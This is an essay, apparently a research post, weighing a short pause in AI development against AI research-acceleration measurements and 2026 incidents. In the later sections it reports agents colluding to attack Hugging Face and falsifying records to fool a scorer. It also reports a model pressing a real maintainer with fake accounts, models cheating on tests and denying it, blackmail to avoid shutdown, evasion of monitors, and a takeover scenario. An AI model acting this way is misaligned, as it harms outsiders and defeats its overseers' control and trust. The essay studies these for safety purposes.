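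The timing objection therefore succeeds against a long pause that depends on public support. It doesn't succeed against a short pause for security, unless the short pause would use up the willingness to pause again, and nobody knows whether it would. Katja Grace writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. If she is right, it is better to pause too early than too late, provided an early pause doesn't undermine a later one.

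### The lead

The most common objection is that a pause gives away the lead. People who raise it accept premise 4 but use it to argue against premise 6, saying that a rival that wouldn't stop later won't stop now either. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously, and thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that slowing down could help authoritarian states gain lasting dominance.

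The worked example gives a rough idea of when a pause would be worthwhile. Suppose the leader has an 18-month lead and pauses for six months to make theft of its weights impossible. It then has 12 months left for a later slowdown. If it doesn't pause, it keeps all 18 months unless someone steals the weights, in which case it has none. On average, the pause leaves it with more time if the chance of such a theft is above one in three. A twelve-month pause leaves only six months, so the chance would have to be above two in three. Christiano guesses that better security would take possibly six to twelve months, so the threshold could be anywhere from one in three to two in three.

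A shorter lead makes the calculation much less favorable, since a six-month pause would use up the entire six-month lead it was supposed to protect. Parrack thinks the American lead in research is only a few months but argues that the United States can safely slow down anyway, because its larger advantage is in computing power, which can't be stolen. He calls the research lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take most of it overnight by theft or distillation. If so, the United States would lose little by giving it up. However, Parrack is defending pacing, in which research continues below full speed, and his argument applies to a complete halt only while the hardware advantage lasts.

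Irving (2026) offers a different reply in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, which answers the blogger Scott Alexander. He proposes that one company stop its capabilities research on its own terms, invite others to join, and resume if they don't. Its researchers would meanwhile move to alignment and products, so the company wouldn't lose them. This limits what the company loses if no one else stops. But Irving concedes that a conditional pause isn't simply easier to win support for than an unconditional one. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

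Lifland wants a pause partly to signal to China that the United States is serious. Under his proposal, American developers would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing whatever the consequences, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead provides, so a pause by one country could not be enough.

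In Astral Codex Ten's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent keeps insisting that China will race ahead, even though the supporter is proposing a pause for both countries. Supporters of a treaty can fairly reply that China would pause too, but Christiano can't, because his pause could begin at a few American companies without any Chinese commitment.

The objection therefore holds against an open-ended pause by one side. It holds against a limited pause only if the lead is short and theft is fairly unlikely, and Christiano thinks theft is likely. A follower that makes much of its progress by copying would also gain less from the leader's pause than the formula implies, because the leader would be producing nothing new to copy.

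### Catching up after a pause

Progress might also speed up after a pause. One worry in the debate around *AI pause will likely backfire* is that development would partly catch up when the pause ended, so dangerous AI would arrive later but the "crunch time" before it would be shorter. People would then have less time with the most informative models, the ones just below the dangerous level. This is another objection to premise 6, and if it is right, a pause now could leave developers with less control later.

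The size of the jump after a pause would depend on what kept growing during it. If laboratories trained no bigger models for six months, as Christiano suggested in Toronto, but their computing power kept growing fivefold a year, they would restart with about 2.2 times as much as before. In the version he gave Patel, laboratories could use new chips as they arrived, so they wouldn't build up unused computing power. Researchers would still collect ideas that they weren't allowed to try, and a large automated workforce could test many of them in the first weeks after the pause.

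Carlsmith counts such a backlog, or "overhang", among the ways restraint could do harm. He also argues against treating restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of ability, so that developers could take each step only after meeting the standard for it. Those rules would release the backlog gradually, but they would require much more than Christiano's halt, which has no stated rule for how fast developers may go afterwards. Without such a rule, the objection is a serious problem for the Toronto version and a smaller one for the other.

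### The price of delay, and whether a pause would end

Some critics could accept every claim about theft and control and still reject the pause because they think delay would do too much harm. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and extend lives, people who die during a pause miss those benefits. Carlsmith reports a 2026 analysis in which Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He finds that they generally gain from a slowdown of at most a few years, even if superintelligence would at first be 99% likely to kill them. On this view, the value of a delay depends on how quickly it reduces the danger. If another year makes AI hardly any safer, waiting only adds a year in which people die of other causes.

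By Carlsmith's figures, a short delay needs to reduce the risk from AI only slightly to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Bostrom assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. By Bostrom's figure, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk from Christiano's 50% to 47.5% to be worthwhile.

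The losses from delay are therefore a weak objection to a pause of six to twelve months. But better security doesn't make a model more obedient, so the pause would lower the risk of takeover mainly if developers later used the time they had protected. A laboratory that secured its weights and then returned to full speed would have accepted the delay for little gain in safety.

A pause that never ended would do far more harm. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends in the short run on investment and that investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding that would leave only the slow improvement of chips to move the field forward. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

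Grace thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about a technology with so much promise. Christiano's proposal would also let companies keep selling their existing models, which would preserve some revenue, though share prices that depend on future models might still fall. wolajacy's fear is also hard to reconcile with the fear of a sudden jump. If funding collapses, there will be no large stock of new chips to set off a jump, and if developers keep buying chips, they have the money to restart.

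Another version of the objection concerns enforcement. *AI pause will likely backfire* opposes even a workable global pause, arguing that the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Carlsmith shares some of this concern about international schemes. He thinks that monitoring algorithmic research thoroughly enough to catch every secret project would quickly become "extremely scary" in itself. He also sees a practical obstacle to ending an international pause. Inspectors might need access to the leader's secret methods to judge whether the next step was safe, and some could pass what they learned to a rival.

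None of this applies to a few companies that stop their own research and can restart it when they choose. Commercial pressure makes them more likely to restart too soon than to never restart. The objection is stronger if the pause must last until laboratories are secure against every possible attack, because no laboratory could ever show that. Developers would need to agree beforehand on how much protection is enough.

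## Measurements of how fast AI is automating AI research

Christiano estimates about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Researchers can measure how fast models improve and how much of the work of improving them AI already does, though nobody can directly measure how far away superintelligence is.

### The finding Christiano cited

In his interview, published on November 16, 2026, Christiano was almost certainly citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Patel asked him in the interview about METR's claim that progress had doubled. Christiano can't have been citing METR's other November report, on how long a task AI can complete, because it came out on November 20.

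Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

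The result depends a lot on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation METR offers for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI's help alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. With the figure of 1.4 from all developers, AI's help alone would make it only about 1.3 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR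 found most informative, which the company said it did to avoid helping other developers.

A single jump in ability can also look like a faster trend, and the difference matters because a single jump wouldn't be self-reinforcing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule this out. Their scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

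Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when its models improve at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in this assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

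### Why the researchers must have sped up more than the research

Cotra points out that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Suppose chips and methods used to contribute equally to the growth of effective compute. If chips keep arriving at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If methods used to contribute two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

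Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, which makes the rate of improvement proportional to

√(labor × computing power for experiments)

Improving methods two to three times as fast with the same chips takes four to nine times as much labor. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates that the labor gain needed today is perhaps tenfold. That would be like every researcher doing ten days of work in a day, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

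The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how much a shortage of chips could slow an intelligence explosion. Christiano's scenario, in which six months of automated research produce more than nearly ten years of algorithmic progress, requires about twenty times the average pace. With a fixed supply of chips for experiments, that would take 20² = 400 times as much labor, or about forty times the gain Cotra infers at Anthropic today, and more as ideas got harder to find. Cotra weights labor and experiments equally for simplicity, and no public measurement establishes the right weighting. If experiments mattered twice as much as labor, the figure would be 20³ = 8,000. Copies of a model can supply a great deal of labor, but running them uses chips that experiments also need.

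METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists chip production, power supply and a lack of research judgment among the things that could make progress stall. The company doesn't think a stall is likely, because none of the trends it measures has started to slow.

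### What share of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic also published an estimate of how much of its research and development is led by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic started with about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Its model, Claude, analyzed how staff did these tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model then graded each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

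By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant that it did most of the task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

Some of the rise from 1% to 26% in six months may come from the way the scale works. A task that Claude does almost alone counts as zero until it qualifies as "led", and many tasks can reach that threshold at about the same time. Claude may also grade its own work too generously. The share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since Claude helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, if people still do the steps that limit the pace of research.

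The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and over 90% in September, according to an October securities filing. Code per engineer was eight times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to the filing, over 45 times in the third. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If 45 times as much code goes with a doubling of progress, most of the extra code can't matter much to the pace of research.

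Surveying the researchers also has problems. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found that a similar survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly. The twelvefold figure that closely matches Cotra's estimate is also self-reported.

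METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by randomly assigning participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The pilot covers only one task, which has a clear goal. It also compares two AI models, so it measures how fast the models are improving but not how much faster people work with AI than without it.

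Full automation depends more on whether AI can choose what to work on. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge that was shown how the session ended rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Using only moments when the researcher had chosen badly favors the models, so the scores are mainly useful for showing improvement over time.

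In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

### Time horizons

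METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first works out the length of each task, then fits a curve to each model's results that gives its chance of success at a given length.

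*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) added longer and harder tasks. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. An AI that completed half of the tasks of that length would be extremely useful to a laboratory. This evidence wouldn't show that it was superintelligent, because the horizon doesn't measure performance on work that is hard to check.

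The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The 270-hour horizon projected for next year could then be anywhere from three to sixteen weeks of work. The data are especially weak for the longest tasks. METR reported in its January 2026 update that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

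Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also isn't always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some earlier growth less impressive but doesn't affect recent growth much, because leading models are well past that range.

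Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

### Mathematics

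Christiano also cited the autumn's mathematical results. One of the most important was OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof dates from October 18, and by the next day it had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In December the LessWrong writer djbinder counted, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year.

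These results are strong evidence against the view that AI only recombines what people already know how to do, but weaker evidence about the speed of AI research. A system working on a proof can try thousands of approaches, discard the failures with little effort and verify a success, whereas an idea for training a large model may look good in a small experiment and then fail in a run that takes months. The pace of solving famous problems rose at least sixteenfold, while METR's measure of Anthropic's progress rose about twofold. The two units aren't comparable, but one would expect this contrast if easy and certain checking makes a large difference.

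Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability, apparently starting with the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warned that the speedup may not extend beyond areas such as mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because correctness is easy to verify.

### Work that is hard to score, and revenue

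METR's November 20 report included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a regular part of AI research, so the models' failure at it is directly relevant to whether AI could take over the whole job. In its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

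Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can evidently top the index and still fall short at ordinary office research, which matters here because METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on a version of that index.

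*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with data from inside laboratories. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates derived from METR's trend are 33 times what OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times what Google reports. If these task lengths also double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so internal work lags the benchmark trend by about a year and a half. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

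This is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "can replace a researcher for three days". It is a weaker objection to METR's finding about Anthropic, which is about how much the models that came out of the research improved. A researcher who gives an AI many short tasks and checks the results can work much faster even if the AI could never manage the whole project.

Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Revenue is a useful check because customers pay for work that no benchmark covers. But the slowdown followed very fast growth. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. Much of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic, whose revenue was growing tenfold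 a year, became a larger share of the total. The combined rate could fall simply because Anthropic couldn't sustain that growth.

Revenue also comes from released models, whereas METR's estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic was using only in-house. Competition can push prices down while models improve. Slower revenue growth is therefore poor evidence that AI research hasn't sped up. It fits better with the narrower suspicion that the gains are larger in checkable work than elsewhere.

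### Why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

The METR assessment changed some forecasts sharply. On November 10, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, a coauthor of the update, had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's forecasting model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to an acceleration as large as the one METR found.

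The group checked its conclusion with several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. An extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027. Most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's internal figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If the true acceleration due to AI is 1.3 rather than 1.7, several of the methods would be wrong for the same reason.

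Patel recorded the discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil later that month. According to Patel, Erdil gives around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo over 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The 20% figure is the top of the range Erdil himself gave. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects progress to speed up a lot afterwards, and thinks AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly.

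Erdil traces the disagreement to the "software-only singularity", a feedback loop that runs a long way without more chips. Kokotajlo thinks that is likely, while Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in it. This explains why their probabilities are fairly close but their dates are far apart. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 because he expects progress to be much more ordinary if the feedback loop dies out.

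A doubling of the pace of progress is compatible with both views. It could be the start of a loop that keeps accelerating, or a large gain from automating the easier parts of the job, with chips and judgment limiting further gains. By Cotra's reasoning, even holding the pace at double the old rate requires AI to contribute more and more labor, because ideas get harder to find and the human workforce grows no faster than before. Evidence that progress kept accelerating while the supply of chips grew at its old rate would support Kokotajlo's view, and a pace that leveled off near twice the old rate would support Erdil's. METR's estimate covers one company over one year, which is too short to tell which view is right, and Anthropic has kept the most relevant data confidential.

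## Incidents and experiments on keeping models under control

Christiano would worry much less about faster AI research if developers could reliably control the systems doing it, or at least notice in time when they couldn't. In several 2026 incidents relevant to both control and detection, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked people or organizations unconnected to the test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

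On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by July 13 about 1,200 of them had found each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

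The incident began because the benchmark mistakenly included programs that can't be broken into by the specified route. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the correct flag for any task. However, they believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags without the attack.

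The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would help everyone on the board, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, some only briefly. At least one refused after judging the plan malicious.

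Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would be useful to the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore underestimate what thousands of them can do together.

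The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions. METR found falsified results in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. These were small trials, and wherever the agents explained their purpose, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The agents did little to hide their reasoning, which is why METR could establish their motives.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. They could not run experiments on the main model involved. They also did not examine how training had produced the behavior, or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances.

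### Mythos 5 and a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. It challenged several models to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, over 122 runs in total. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 actions occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

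In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no real-world harm.

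AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI hadn't told the models to stay off the internet. Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, and in August AISI didn't yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real. If the model had made an honest mistake, the incident would be a lesson in test design and would reveal little about the model's willingness to do harm.

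AISI tested that explanation by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary Mythos 5 was working from before it submitted the malicious code. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and was not part of the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the consequences of an attack.

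With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. That fell to 3 of 25 when the summary also contained a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK". An honest mistake can't explain the attacks, because the model gave the right answer when asked but acted as though it were false.

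Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would hurt someone. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

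Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often argued that the project must be bait because it contained a file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so this stranger had to be fake. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reasoning that let them finish tasks, but they had too little information about the training to confirm this.

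### A hundred other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this was an isolated event by running eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counting how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model didn't go through with an attack, they also recorded the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
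|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

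GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it judged that an attack would be hard to carry out, so its score could rise in an easier setting. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from models recognizing the test, as Christiano warned in Toronto. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

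A model's belief that everything is simulated isn't fully reassuring, because models also believe this when it's false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model suspected a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work.

A perfect score doesn't prove that a model never attacks. A model with a true attack rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs, the number Opus 5.5 had, without an attack. At that rate, a batch of 20,000 agents would include about 200 attackers. The scenarios all involved cybersecurity and began after the agent had already failed several times, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. AISI says that its test conditions don't reflect how customers use Mythos 5.

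### How late people noticed

OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, about two months before the Hugging Face attack, according to a company presentation that METR cites. OpenAI told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the internal system behind the message board on June 26. Agents kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, when Hugging Face cut off their access to its systems.

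Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, from January, which staff found only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that two of the organizations in the first three cases hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

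AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. In July 2026, people could still stop the agents easily once they knew what was happening. The delays before discovery are much better evidence for Christiano's fear that developers won't notice in time than for his fear that they won't be able to act. Several months is also about as long as he thinks AI might need to go from moderate effects to superhuman ability.

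Misconduct by models may get harder to detect. Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. In December 2026, AISI wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

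### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behavior in training to carry over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas. In each, a model can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the dilemmas.

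The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

The researchers got the same improvement with 1/28 as much data by training the model on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Training the model to give advice improved its behavior when it had to act itself. It also did better on a separate, broader audit. Training on dilemmas close to the test, by contrast, improved the test score without reducing misbehavior on separate audits. That is arguably worse than no training, because it hides a problem without fixing it.

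Training on documents describing Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical alignment training if they had previously been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Evidently, how a model generalizes from alignment training can depend on what it has already learned about itself.

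Seven months later, Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some methods carry over but the most obvious one does not. The May results came from older models and mostly from short, invented dilemmas.

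Anthropic has used methods like these in its models since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 presumably received some such training. Yet in AISI's replays it answered ethical questions about the attack well and attacked anyway, the opposite of what one would hope training on advice would achieve. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Automated AI research, on which Christiano's scenario depends, consists of such tasks.

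### From cheating to takeover

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarizes how Christiano thinks a takeover could happen. It begins with something like the Hugging Face attack, but with much more capable agents inside a company that is automating its research. The agents gain effective control of the company and copy themselves outside it. Billions of copies then take control of infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the US government.

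Christiano thinks training for reward could lead to a loss of control even if the agents didn't hate people or want power for its own sake. In July, agents trying to get a passing score tried to tamper with the scoring and with the records it might use. He thinks a far more capable system with the same aim could secure its score better by controlling the computers that calculate it and the people who might change the score or switch the system off. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with.

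The July incidents resemble the beginning of this story. Agents cooperated on a large scale against their developer's intentions, and some then got into the developer's own systems. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, on July 19 five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. None of the story's later steps is known to have happened. The Hugging Face attack also faded after many of the agents' runs, including those of its main coordinators, ended on July 12. METR doesn't know why the runs ended, but the effect on the attack shows how much the agents depended on machines that OpenAI controlled, whereas a system capable of takeover would have to survive being switched off.

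Tests on current models can't show whether a much more capable one would manage that. Good behavior now also can't establish that a superintelligence would behave well, because it would face situations its developers had never been able to test, including ones where it could win. Tests are better at disproving claims of safety. Until July, a laboratory could argue that its agents wouldn't attack strangers to complete an exercise.

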